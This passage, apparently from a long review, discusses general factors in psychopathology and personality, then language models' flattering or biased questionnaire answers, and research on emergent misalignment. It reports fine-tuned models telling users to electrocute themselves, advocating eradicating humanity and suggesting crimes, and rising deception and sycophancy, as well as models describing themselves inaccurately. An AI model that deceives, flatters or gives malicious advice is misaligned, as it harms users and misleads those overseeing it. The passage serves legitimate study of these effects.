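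Pettersson, whose paired adjectives provided some of the strongest evidence that the GFP reflects evaluation, defends *p*. In *On the psychometric properties and genomic etiology of the general factor* (2025), he cautiously proposes that people high on *p* struggle to adjust their self-control to the situation. This would explain why *p* covers both anxious rigidity and recklessness, since too much control can be as harmful as too little. The idea comes from Jack Block's concept of ego-resiliency, which Dunkel and colleagues identify with the GFP.

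### Models that fit too easily

Much of the early support for *p* came from the good fit of bifactor models. If insomnia is mainly a symptom of depression but is also slightly more common among heavy drinkers, a model that assigns insomnia only to the internalizing factor cannot reproduce that extra link. A bifactor model can partly reproduce it by giving insomnia a higher loading on *p*, even if no general liability exists.

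Murray and Johnson showed this effect in 2013 with simulated scores on ability tests. They created three data sets of 500 people from the same three-factor structure. Two of the data sets also contained three to six cross-loadings of .2 and a few small correlations between individual tests. The bifactor model fitted better than the higher-order model in both of these.

Greene, Eaton and colleagues (2019) extended this work to psychopathology with a large set of simulations in *Are Fit Indices Used to Test Psychopathology Structure Biased?* The fit indices mostly favoured the bifactor model over the correlated-factors model, and the researchers concluded that such comparisons may mislead.

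Bader and Moshagen (2022), in *No Probifactor Model Fit Index Bias*, reply that the indices are not biased and tend to select the best of the models compared. When the true structure contains complications that neither model includes, both models are wrong, and the bifactor model may be the closer approximation. This defends the fit indices but gives little support to *p*. Bonifay, Cai and colleagues add that a bifactor model can fit very different patterns of data, including implausible ones, so its good fit is weak evidence for the theory. Caspi and colleagues accept that the usual fit indices favour bifactor models and no longer base their case on fit.

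### Loadings that change between studies

If *p* is a real common cause, it should affect the same symptoms to a similar degree in different samples. *A critical evaluation of the p-factor literature* (Watts, Greene and colleagues, 2023) found that it apparently does not. In studies of young people that used one family of questionnaires, the loadings of three scales thought to be central to *p* ranged from .17 to .87. The correlation between *p* and negative emotionality ranged from .13 to .88 across ten studies. In an earlier analysis of 2,498 children, Watts and colleagues removed one scale at a time and re-estimated the general factor. The congruence coefficient, which measures how similar two sets of loadings are, fell as low as .11.

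Pettersson attributes much of this variation to differences in how researchers collected the data. The eight lowest loadings came from one Dutch study that combined ratings by parents, teachers, observers and the children themselves, and six of the eight were for teachers' ratings. The two highest correlations with negative emotionality came from studies where one person reported everything on one occasion. Several of the lowest came from studies that used two raters or took measurements years apart.

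These explanations are convincing, but if *p* is strongest when one person answers every question and weak when teachers and parents both contribute, that is the pattern critics expect from rater bias.

Pettersson also repeated the removal test in ten data sets, with between 2,900 and 909,699 people each. The congruence coefficients ranged from .97 to 1.00, so the instability in the sample of children does not seem typical. However, this coefficient is generous when every loading is positive. Suppose that three disorders load .80, .65 and .50 in one sample and .50, .65 and .80 in another. The order is completely reversed, yet the congruence is

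(.80 × .50 + .65 × .65 + .50 × .80) ÷ (.80² + .65² + .50²) = .93

which is only just below the .95 that researchers treat as a match. Correlations between the loadings are stricter. In Pettersson's ten data sets, they ranged from .31 to 1.00, with averages of .91 or more in nine of the ten. (Pettersson points out that these correlations can be too strict, because the loadings on a general factor seldom differ much.)

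In another test, he reversed the order of the loadings, so that the disorders with the highest loadings on *p* received the lowest. People's scores on the original and reversed factors still correlated at .87 on average across eight samples. This is reassuring for a clinician who wants to rank patients by overall severity, but it is not evidence of a common cause, because two weighted totals of the same positively correlated items usually agree whatever the weights.

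van Bork and colleagues argued in 2017 that the true structure may not be a factor model at all. Disorders might instead cause one another, as when anxiety leads to drinking and drinking to depression. Pettersson replies that in such a system the general factor should grow stronger over time, whereas a meta-analysis of 65 longitudinal studies found that its strength stayed constant from childhood to adolescence. But the strength could also stay constant if the disorders had already reached a steady pattern by childhood.

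### Symptoms reported by several people

Rater bias is a serious concern because nearly every question about symptoms is unflattering, and people differ in how readily they admit to faults. The Lund group reworded personality items neutrally, but researchers cannot easily do the same with symptom questions, because distress and harm are part of what those questions measure.

Watts and colleagues compared reports by children, parents and teachers on the same 18 symptoms in three samples, the largest with 2,119 children. The general factor shrank once the model allowed for differences between raters. This could mean that raters are biased, or that parents and teachers see different behaviour at home and at school.

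To separate these explanations, Pettersson reanalysed data on 940 people whom five to eight judges had observed in the same interviews, discussions and meals for one to three days. He averaged the judges' ratings on 100 descriptions and extracted the first principal component. "Fearful" (.77) and "anxious" (.76) loaded positively on it, while "charming" (−.72) and "social poise, presence" (−.80) loaded negatively. He takes this as a sign that a general factor can emerge without the biases of individual raters.

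The component looks more like social anxiety than general psychopathology. "Guileful, manipulative" loaded .09, "rebellious" −.02 and "dependable, responsible" −.15, so it hardly covers externalizing problems. Averaging across judges also does not remove impressions they all share, such as a liking for charming people.

*In search of the p-factor* (Dai, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Minnesota, offers a more direct test. Dai, whose adviser was Colin DeYoung, analysed several informants' ratings on two measures of personality disorder, combining models that separate traits from raters with exploratory and higher-order factor models. Individual raters' biases may have somewhat exaggerated the correlations, but *p* did not seem to be entirely an artefact. By contrast, DeYoung's study of normal personality, with similar controls, found no consistent correlation between Stability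 and Plasticity, and so little support for a GFP. The thesis covers a limited range of symptoms, and opinions the informants share could still produce part of the remaining factor.

### Diagnoses and court records

The largest difference between the two disputes is that researchers can extract *p* from data that don't come from questionnaires. In national records on 909,699 Swedish adults, 14 psychiatric diagnoses all loaded on a general factor, with loadings from .47 for eating disorders to .79 for depression. Other Swedish analyses included criminal convictions. Studies of the GFP have used records for outcomes such as grades and sales, but they have always extracted the factor itself from people's descriptions of personality.

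Records have their own biases, however. A person who sees a psychiatrist about one problem is more likely to receive a diagnosis for another. Suppose that 10% of people see a psychiatrist, that each of two unrelated disorders is diagnosed in 20% of them, and that nobody else receives a diagnosis. Each diagnosis then appears in 2% of the population and both appear together in .4%, so they correlate at

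(.004 − .02 × .02) ÷ (.02 × .98) = .18

Contact with psychiatrists cannot explain the correlations in the British twin study, because interviewers questioned everyone, and a habit of admitting to faults cannot easily explain convictions. The case for *p* is stronger because the factor appears in both kinds of data. But overlapping definitions affect both. For example, poor sleep and poor concentration are criteria for depression, generalized anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder, much as some personality items belong to two traits.

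Pettersson also reports that the general factor predicted later suicidal thoughts, overdoses and criminal convictions, over and above the narrower factors, in Swedish studies where different sources supplied the symptoms and the outcomes. In a bifactor model this is an easy test, because the narrower factors contain only what is left after the model removes *p*. Caspi and colleagues used a harder test, controlling for ordinary internalizing, externalizing and thought disorder scores. The links between *p* and all the risk factors they measured then fell to about zero (−.01 to .02). They conclude that *p* efficiently summarizes the three dimensions, which is reasonable but does not establish that *p* causes them. Fried and colleagues made a similar point when they found that *p* correlated at .99 and .87 with a simple count of diagnoses in two waves of a survey. Pettersson considers these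 correlations inflated, because the model did not let the narrower factors correlate with the count.

Two other objections to the GFP are weaker against *p*. Researchers do not have to decide which end of a symptom scale is the bad one, as they do with introversion or traditionalism. *p* usually stands above three broad factors, which is enough to determine its loadings, whereas the single correlation between Stability and Plasticity is not enough to determine the loadings of a GFP above them.

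### Genes for general psychopathology

Family and twin studies suggest that different disorders share genetic influences. In 2022, Grotzinger and colleagues looked for these influences among single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), points where people's DNA commonly differs by one letter. Across 11 disorders, they found 66 SNPs associated with *p* in a bifactor model but only two in a higher-order model. They saw little use for a single dimension of genetic risk.

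Their test compares a simple model, in which a SNP affects only *p*, with a more complex one, and rejects the simple model if it fits significantly worse. Pettersson simulated 100 samples of 10,000 people to check the test. When a SNP affected only *p*, the test gave the correct result 96% of the time. When the SNP affected both *p* and at least one narrower factor, the test rejected *p* about 98% of the time, even though the SNP did affect *p*. Estimating the SNP's effects on all the factors at once detected the effect on *p* about 93% of the time.

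The simulation shows that Grotzinger and colleagues could have missed genes that influence *p*, but not that such genes exist. Pettersson claims only that a genetic basis is possible. There is less genetic evidence for the GFP, since the five polygenic scores that Woodley of Menie and colleagues analysed yielded no general factor.

### How far *p* and the GFP share causes

If the GFP and the *p* factor reflected the same characteristic, a low GFP score would amount to a high *p* score. Waaktaar, Skaug and Torgersen (2025), in *The etiological relationship between the general factors of psychopathology and personality*, tested this in 1,538 pairs of Norwegian twins, who answered questionnaires up to three times between the ages of 12 and 22. They extracted a GFP from the Big Five and a *p* factor from seven kinds of symptoms, including depression, eating problems and delinquency. They report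 that the GFP explained 44% of the variance and the *p* factor 43%, but the loadings imply 31% and 35%, so the larger figures probably describe first principal components.

The two factors correlated at −.44 to −.51 when measured at the same time. The researchers then separated each person's stable level from temporary changes and found that a rise or fall in one factor hardly predicted a later change in the other. The largest effect, from personality to symptoms, explained 1% of the variation in the changes. This is evidence against either factor steadily shaping the other during these years, although questionnaires about two years apart could miss quicker effects.

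The stable levels were mostly genetic, and the genetic influences on the two factors correlated at −.55. About a quarter of the genetic variance in each factor was shared with the other, as was 14% of the variance from experiences that differ between twins. These figures imply a correlation of about −.46 between the stable scores, roughly two thirds of it due to shared genes:

genes: √(.26 × .57 × .63) = .31

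experiences: √(.14 × .43 × .37) = .15

Waaktaar and colleagues conclude that the factors are related but distinct. But the twins described both their personalities and their symptoms, so an inherited tendency to see oneself unfavourably would increase the estimated genetic overlap. The true overlap might then be less than a quarter.

The overlap also depends on which traits dominate the GFP. In this study, extraversion loaded .71 and openness .65, while agreeableness loaded only .25. A general factor with more agreeableness in it might overlap more with delinquency and conduct problems. Polek, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Personality dimensions emerging during adolescence and young adulthood*, found a general factor of that kind in 2,443 people aged 14 to 25, using questionnaires about callousness, impulsivity, narcissism and odd or suspicious thinking. It had an omega hierarchical of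 .80, and high scorers described themselves as cold, distrustful and uneasy with others. Polek and colleagues interpret the factor as impaired social functioning, nearly the reverse of the social effectiveness that proponents see in the GFP. But their participants also rated themselves, and most of the questionnaires asked mainly about faults.

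## Language models' answers to personality questionnaires

A language model predicts the next word of a text. Developers usually train chat models further, on examples of good answers and ratings of answers, so that they act as helpful assistants. To give a model a questionnaire, researchers send it each statement with a rating scale and ask it to reply with a single number. They treat each model as one respondent, so a general factor among models would mean that models with desirable scores on one trait tend to have desirable scores on the others.

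### More desirable answers when the test is recognisable

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave several models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches, starting a new conversation for each batch. The answers became more socially desirable as the number of questions per batch increased. With one question at a time, GPT-4's five trait scores lay between 2.87 and 3.64 on a scale whose midpoint is 3. With 20 at a time, its neuroticism score was .85 points lower and its other four scores were .73 to .96 points higher. The average change was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores.

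The models' answers apparently depended on whether the questions looked like a personality test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 needed only five random questions to recognize a personality survey with over 90% accuracy. When the researchers stated in the prompt that this was a Big Five test, answers to questions asked one at a time shifted about as much as answers to questions asked in batches of five. Reversing every item reduced GPT-4's shift from 1.22 standard deviations to .54, so a habit of agreeing may explain part of the shift but not all of it.

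As with job applicants, a shift that every model made equally would leave the correlations between traits unchanged. Between one and ten questions per batch, the average shift ranged from .18 standard deviations for Llama 2 to 1.06 for GPT-4, and the variance of the eight models' shifts was about .09. Suppose that two traits are otherwise unrelated, and that each model shifts both by its own average. If models otherwise varied as much as people do, the shifts would produce a correlation of

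.09 ÷ (1 + .09) = .08

If models varied only half as much as people, the correlation would be .09 ÷ (.25 + .09) = .26, which is about the size of the correlations among the Big Five in human self-ratings.

Models' flattering answers probably come in part from the training that turns them into assistants. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compared how people and models judge short descriptions of people, and found that desirability effects were particularly strong in models with this training.

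### High or low numbers whatever the item describes

A model may also choose high or low numbers regardless of what the statement describes. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured this tendency in 56 models with a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, the IPIP-NEO-300, and compared them with 20,993 people. They described each answer as

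answer = m + k × (trait − m) + b + error

Here m is the midpoint of the scale and b is the respondent's bias towards high or low numbers. The sign k is +1 for a forward item such as "I worry about things" and −1 for a reversed item such as "I keep my cool". Averaging over many items gives

forward mean = trait + b

reversed mean = 2m − trait + b

If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward means have low reversed means, and the two correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in b, both means rise together and the correlation is positive. When bias and trait are unrelated, the share of the variation that comes from bias is

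(1 + correlation) ÷ 2

For neuroticism, the correlation was −.82 among people and +.68 among models, so bias accounted for 9% of the differences between people and 84% of those between models. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the differences between people and 81% to 90% of those between models. Excluding the five models that gave every item the same number lowers the range for models only to 78% to 87%.

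This bias resembles acquiescence, although some models leaned towards high numbers and others towards low ones. It can make a questionnaire look much more reliable than it is. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 scales and tasks covering personality and risk-taking. In those with almost no reversed items, the items correlated at .61 on average across models, which researchers would normally read as strong evidence of a trait. In those with a balance of forward and reversed items, the average was close to zero. Among people, balance made much less difference.

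The method cannot detect flattery, however. Suppose that a model also tilts every answer by an amount d towards the more flattering pole. For conscientiousness, that means a higher number on forward items and a lower one on reversed items:

forward mean = trait + d + b

reversed mean = 2m − trait − d + b

The tilt has the same sign as the trait in both equations, so the equations determine only the sum of tilt and trait. No number of forward and reversed items can separate the two.

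A model might have a true score of 3 on both conscientiousness and neuroticism, a tilt of .5 toward flattering answers, and a bias of .2 toward agreeing. Its forward and reversed means for conscientiousness would be 3.7 and 2.7. Adding half their difference to the midpoint of 3 gives an estimated trait score of 3.5, and subtracting the midpoint from half their sum gives the correct bias, .2. For neuroticism, where low scores are flattering, the means would be 2.7 and 3.7 and the estimated score 2.5. The calculation removes the bias exactly, but the model still appears more conscientious and calmer than it is. If models differed in the size of the tilt, their corrected scores would correlate in the pattern of the GFP. Meyer and colleagues accept that social desirability appears as trait variance in their analysis.

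In their results, however, trait and tilt together account for only 10% to 19% of the differences between these models, so the models differed little in how flatteringly they answered. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because Meyer and colleagues asked each question in a new conversation, the condition in which GPT-4's answers had been least flattering. The method measures only differences between models, so it would not detect a tilt that all 56 shared equally.

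More capable models were less biased, but still more biased than people. Among the 46 models with publicly available weights, bias fell only slightly with size. Across the scales that allowed a comparison, bias averaged .48 for these models and .23 for ten proprietary ones, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. It was .09 for the average human respondent.

### One component across 45 questionnaires

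The clearest candidate for a general factor among models comes from *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 50 models 45 questionnaires about personality, emotions, thinking styles, values and well-being, reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, and extracted the first principal component of the 45 scores. It explained 47.1% of the variance, and the second explained 12.0%. If the questionnaires had been unrelated, the first component would have explained roughly 8% by chance.

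Plisiecki and colleagues first suspected that the component reflected how readily models attribute experiences to themselves, because items at its high end tended to use words for bodily symptoms and distress. To test this, they asked the models to answer as a typical human would. Under this instruction, the models' answers differed much less from one another on some items, including ones about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. The researchers then built a score that gave the most weight to the items where these differences shrank most, and it correlated at .864 with the component.

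Three psychology interns who did not know the hypothesis also rated the items on six properties. In an analysis of 289 items that included all six properties, items about inner life tended to correlate positively with the component (standardized coefficient .233) and socially desirable items negatively (−.406). The models' scores on a questionnaire designed to detect desirable responding had an absolute correlation of .910 with the component.

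At one end of the component, models accept statements about moods and sensations, as well as relatively unflattering statements. At the other end, they reject both kinds and accept flattering statements. In the human GFP, by contrast, the desirable ends of the traits go together. A model that disagrees with every statement about feelings will reject both "I often feel lonely" and "I am moved by other people's troubles", so its answers will make it look emotionally stable, which is desirable, but also cold, which is undesirable.

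The six properties explained only 22.1% of the differences between items, so most of the component's meaning is unknown. Bias towards high or low numbers may account for some of the rest. Plisiecki and colleagues weighted the items by the models' answers instead of using the published scoring keys, so forward and reversed items may not cancel this bias as they would in a balanced questionnaire.

Models from the same developer also scored very differently. GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest score, −10.34, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.42. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.54 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 5.52. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that developers train models both to be agreeable and to avoid presenting themselves as human, which would link the two halves of the component. They doubt that developers aim for a particular score on it, because models from the same company differ so much.

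### Choosing between equally flattering statements

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tried to remove self-flattery from models' answers with the forced-choice format that employers use against faking. They arranged 60 Big Five statements in 30 pairs. The two statements in each pair described different traits but were almost equally desirable, such as "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure". Two language models rated the statements' desirability, and on a sample of trait adjectives their ratings correlated at .95 with people's.

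Nine models each answered as 50 invented people whose Big Five scores the researchers had set in advance. The models answered once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression. Each time, they gave ordinary ratings of the 60 statements and also marked, on a seven-point scale, which statement in each of the 30 pairs fitted better and by how much.

With ordinary ratings, the instruction to impress shifted all five traits in the desirable direction in all nine models, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. With the pairs, only four of the 45 shifts were significant. In most models, the average shift fell from above half a standard deviation of the individual changes to below it. Estimates from the pairs matched the assigned personalities somewhat less well, although the correlation between assigned and estimated scores stayed above .50 for most models.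 This may be partly because the pairs supplied half as many answers.

Another part may come from the matching itself. In each of the 30 pairs, both statements describe either the desirable or the undesirable ends of their traits, so a general trait would largely cancel out along with the flattery. Okada and colleagues drew the invented people's scores from the correlations in the largest meta-analysis of the Big Five, which built in a general factor that the pairs would tend to hide. The study is good evidence that models can give flattering answers on request and that matched pairs mostly prevent this, but its format could not show whether models differ in a real general trait.

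### Questionnaire answers and behaviour

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with other raters' judgments of their behaviour, as studies of people do. Questionnaires written for people might fail with models because they ask about parties and moods, so Contreras wrote 300 items about things assistants do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times.

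The answers formed five factors. The broadest, Responsiveness, combined items from 11 of the 12 kinds of behaviour Contreras started with, and he describes it as a "good assistant" factor. Models high on it describe themselves as adapting to the user, organising their answers well and engaging with the question. The others were Deference (staying within the request and withholding judgment), Guardedness, Boldness and Verbosity. The factors were nearly the same in two halves of the data, and their reliabilities were at least .93.

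Contreras then collected 2,500 replies from the same models to ordinary requests. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies on the five factors, and three LLM judges (language models that score other models' output) rated all 2,500. No judge rated models from its own developer. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and LLM judges | People and LLM judges |
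|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

People and judges largely agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' self-descriptions hardly matched either group's ratings. Guardedness is the clearest case, because people's ratings of it were the most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself nearly two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, yet people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Self-reports and people's ratings agreed noticeably only for Verbosity. Even after correction for random error, their correlations on the first four factors were between −.18 and .26.

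On the "good assistant" factor, self-reports agreed much better with LLM judges' ratings than with people's. If Contreras had used only LLM judges, the self-reports would have seemed fairly valid. Length, formatting and exclamation marks did not explain the agreement, which rose to .67 after he controlled for them. The agreement may arise because the judges and the rated models were trained in similar ways, so that the judges give higher ratings to a style of answering that goes with a favourable self-description.

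The difference between .53 and .18 is only just significant (*p* = .042), and Contreras did not correct for testing several factors. He also checked whether a single quality could explain all three sets of ratings. If it did, the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings should be at least .53 × .59 = .31. The observed .18 is lower, but with only 25 models the gap could be due to chance.

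*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turned questionnaire statements about empathy, impulsiveness and two other traits into more than 2,000 situations in which a user asks what to do. Across 25 models, ratings of the statements were also poor predictors of the advice. Models often endorsed thinking before acting but then recommended the impulsive course. Giving advice is not quite the same as acting, but it is what users mostly ask assistants for.

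Answers to questions about a specific act can predict a model's behaviour better than answers to questions about a broad trait. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 11 models under many combinations of settings and examined whether a model's answers and behaviour changed together. When the questions concerned the model's intentions in the coming task and were asked in the same conversation as the task, the answers correlated at .40 on average with behaviour in three tasks, which covered risk-taking, honesty about confidence, and resistance to social pressure. The best correlations for the Big Five on these tasks were .06 to .07. That is low even compared with people, in whom broad traits rarely correlate above .20 with a single kind of behaviour.

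Some of the .40 probably arises because the model's earlier answers are still in the text it is continuing. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the agreement between answers and behaviour disappeared for giving in to social pressure. It survived better for honesty and stereotyped associations, where behaviour depends less on the immediate prompt. Even so, when a model reported a stronger intention to categorise people without bias, it tended to give more stereotyped answers in the task that followed.

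### Profiles that belong to particular models

Models' answers to personality questionnaires are reproducible enough to identify which model gave them. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times in each language. A classifier trained on some of the runs identified the model behind a new run about 81% to 84% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. A classifier trained on one language and tested on the other did so up to 78% of the time.

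Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias towards high or low numbers is stable, so reproducibility is not enough to show what the answers measure. In Shao and colleagues' study, the pattern of unanswered items alone identified the model in 67% to 78% of cases. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) reviews earlier work in which scores changed substantially when researchers rephrased a prompt or changed the order of the options.

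Shao and colleagues also found something that looks like a general factor. Among the nine models, those that scored higher on prosocial attitudes and emotional stability tended to score lower on dominance, opposition to equality, excuses for wrongdoing and enjoyment of cruelty. With so few respondents, one unusual model can produce such a pattern. The largest differences between pairs of models mostly involved Kimi-K2, which scored highest on dominance and opposition to equality. Most of the models shared a desirable profile, which Shao and colleagues attribute to the models' training.

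In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how concrete or how morally good each word is, to separate each model's individual reactions from its general bias. Rating all words higher than other models do counts as bias, while rating particular words higher counts as individuality. Individuality accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average and was far above chance on every scale. A model's individual deviations on one scale were also predictable from those on the others.

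The individuality was smallest, at 4.8%, for ratings of how pleasant or unpleasant a word is. Models therefore differ least on the scale closest to a general evaluation of good and bad. This suggests that they largely agree on which words are compliments, which would help any of them give flattering answers. This agreement doesn't show that the models behave alike, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the individual differences they found predict behaviour.

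### What a general factor among models can show

A common component in models' answers helps predict how a model will answer other questionnaires. It is also a reason not to interpret each score separately. If one model scores higher than another on both empathy and anxiety, it may simply agree more readily with statements about feelings, without having more empathy.

The same component is not evidence that models at its desirable end behave better. That would require each model's self-reported traits to match other raters' judgments, and for four of Contreras's five factors they hardly match. The test that researchers use on people, which correlates one rater's score on one trait with another rater's score on a different trait, is also impractical with 25 models. The standard error of a small correlation would be about .20, several times the size of the correlations found in people. Models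 from the same developer also share training data and methods, so they are not independent respondents.

Researchers can, however, retrain a model on one kind of behaviour and record what else changes, which they cannot do with a person. Experiments on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour, use this method and do not rely on the model's description of itself.

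## Whether good and bad traits move together in language models

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) using 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves and argued for eradicating humanity.

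Training on wrong advice can have the same effect as training on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect advice in one of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They then asked each copy 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed an intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts. Incorrect advice in any of the fields led to such answers, and correct advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

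Fine-tuning lets researchers run an experiment on traits that they cannot run on people. They can train two copies of one model on the same questions, giving one copy good answers and the other bad answers, so later differences between the copies come from the answers. But this tests what else changes when one behaviour is changed, and models and people may ordinarily come to differ through other processes.

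### A "toxic persona" inside the model

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for what had changed inside GPT-4o. This tool breaks a model's internal activity down into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic or style. They compared the model's activity on the test questions before and after fine-tuning, and picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, that had increased most. They then steered the model, which means adding a feature to its activity or subtracting it while the model writes an answer. For ten features, adding the feature to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned copies made their answers less malicious.

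The strongest of the ten responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Among the models they examined, the size of its increase was enough to tell every misaligned copy from every aligned one. It also rose when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although the models gave malicious answers only when that share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

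One proposed explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character from the text it first trains on. A malicious character is likely to give bad car advice, so fine-tuning on bad car advice makes the model write more like that character and pick up its other habits. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise argues that the fine-tuning draws on a representation of character that the model already has. The effect on behaviour was small in that study, however. Copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.75% to 5.25% of the time, and the original model gave none.

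A model could in principle learn to give bad advice only about cars. In 2026 Anna Soligo and colleagues argued that this narrow change is harder to train than general harmfulness. The persona account would explain why, since becoming generally harmful is a single change that makes all the bad answers more likely, while being harmful only about cars also requires the model to treat cars differently from other topics.

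Models can, however, learn a narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) followed models through fine-tuning and found that broad misalignment appeared late, after the model had nearly mastered the narrow task. In their tests with medical data, stopping early prevented the spread to general untruthfulness in 67% of cases. The broad change may follow the narrow one as continued training makes the bad answers more and more likely.

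### Eight kinds of misbehaviour

A general factor requires many traits to move together, but most studies report only one misalignment score. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, in eight models that they each fine-tuned on 13 sets of bad examples. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the 13 sets, they also fine-tuned each model on the same questions with good answers. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for it to increase:

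shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 20% of its answers before fine-tuning and 40% afterwards, the shift is .20 ÷ .80 = .25. The table gives the average shifts.

| Behaviour | After bad answers | After good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | .43 | −.11 |
| Hallucination (stating falsehoods as facts) | .25 | .03 |
| Discrimination | .24 | −.01 |
| Hostility to humanity | .23 | .00 |
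| Abusive language | .21 | .00 |
| Dangerous content | .18 | −.02 |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | .13 | .00 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | .04 | −.02 |

All eight bad traits rose after bad answers, and most hardly changed after good ones. This is the clearest evidence that bad traits move together in language models.

Domingues and colleagues also correlated the eight shifts across the 104 combinations of model and training set. The first principal component explained 77.5% of the variance, and all eight behaviours loaded on it in the same direction. Comparing this with the far smaller share that the first component of the Big Five explains in people is misleading, because fine-tuning changed some models much more than others. Average shifts ranged from .001 for Qwen3.8-27B to .565 for Ministral-3-14B. If one model learned twice as much as another from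 every training example, all eight behaviours would shift more in that model, and a large common component would appear even if each behaviour had its own separate cause. The researchers removed average differences between training sets but not between models, so the 77.5% partly reflects how strongly fine-tuning affects each model.

Deception was partly separate from the other behaviours. It dominated the second component, which explained 9.8% of the variance, and help with weapons dominated the third. Honesty-Humility similarly fits poorly with the general factor in people. But the LLM judges that scored the answers agreed least with a human annotator on deception and help with weapons, so scoring errors may explain part of the separation.

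Models with the same score can also behave very differently. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley's original eight questions, 68% differed by more than .20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with one feature at a time, adding the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors. Adding a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors.

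### Harm that fades with distance

If fine-tuning replaced a model's usual character with a malicious one, the model should behave badly whatever the subject. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this by measuring how far each of several hundred users' questions lay from the training data, using the original model's internal activity. Over 12 combinations of model and training data, harm fell with distance, with an average correlation of −.73. (The researchers seem to have averaged the harm scores over groups of up to 20 questions, which makes a correlation look stronger than it is for single questions.)

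Li and colleagues then compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with the same models prompted to be evil. On a broader set of 2,000 questions, the average correlation was −.745 after fine-tuning and −.082 with the evil prompt, though the separate results were less clear-cut than the averages. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil |
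|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −.856 | −.079 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −.644 | −.280 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −.645 | −.663 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −.836 | +.693 |

In Olmo, the evil prompt produced the same decline as fine-tuning, and in Gemma it produced a strong trend in the opposite direction. The average of −.082 therefore describes only Qwen3.5 well. The fine-tuned models are much more consistent, which is the better evidence that fine-tuning and role-playing differ.

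Other studies also found that the effect is uneven and partly predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could predict from a model's activity before fine-tuning how misaligned its answer to a question would be afterward. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a model trained on wrong career advice gave misaligned answers most often to questions about safety and harm, and less often, though still at a substantial rate, to questions about its worldview or everyday relationships.

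A decline with distance could still come from a persona that some questions bring out more than others, though it rules out one that is equally active everywhere. Similarly, a person can be patient with customers and short-tempered at home, and psychologists still find it useful to say how patient that person is on average.

Li and colleagues' stronger objection is that fine-tuning on different kinds of bad data can change a model in different directions. Researchers calculate a direction by subtracting the model's average activity when it gives aligned answers from its average when it gives misaligned ones. Soligo and colleagues had found nearly the same direction after fine-tuning on different kinds of bad advice. In Olmo, Li and colleagues also found similar directions for medical and financial advice, with a cosine of .77 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated), but the cosine for medical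 advice and insecure code was −.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.28%.

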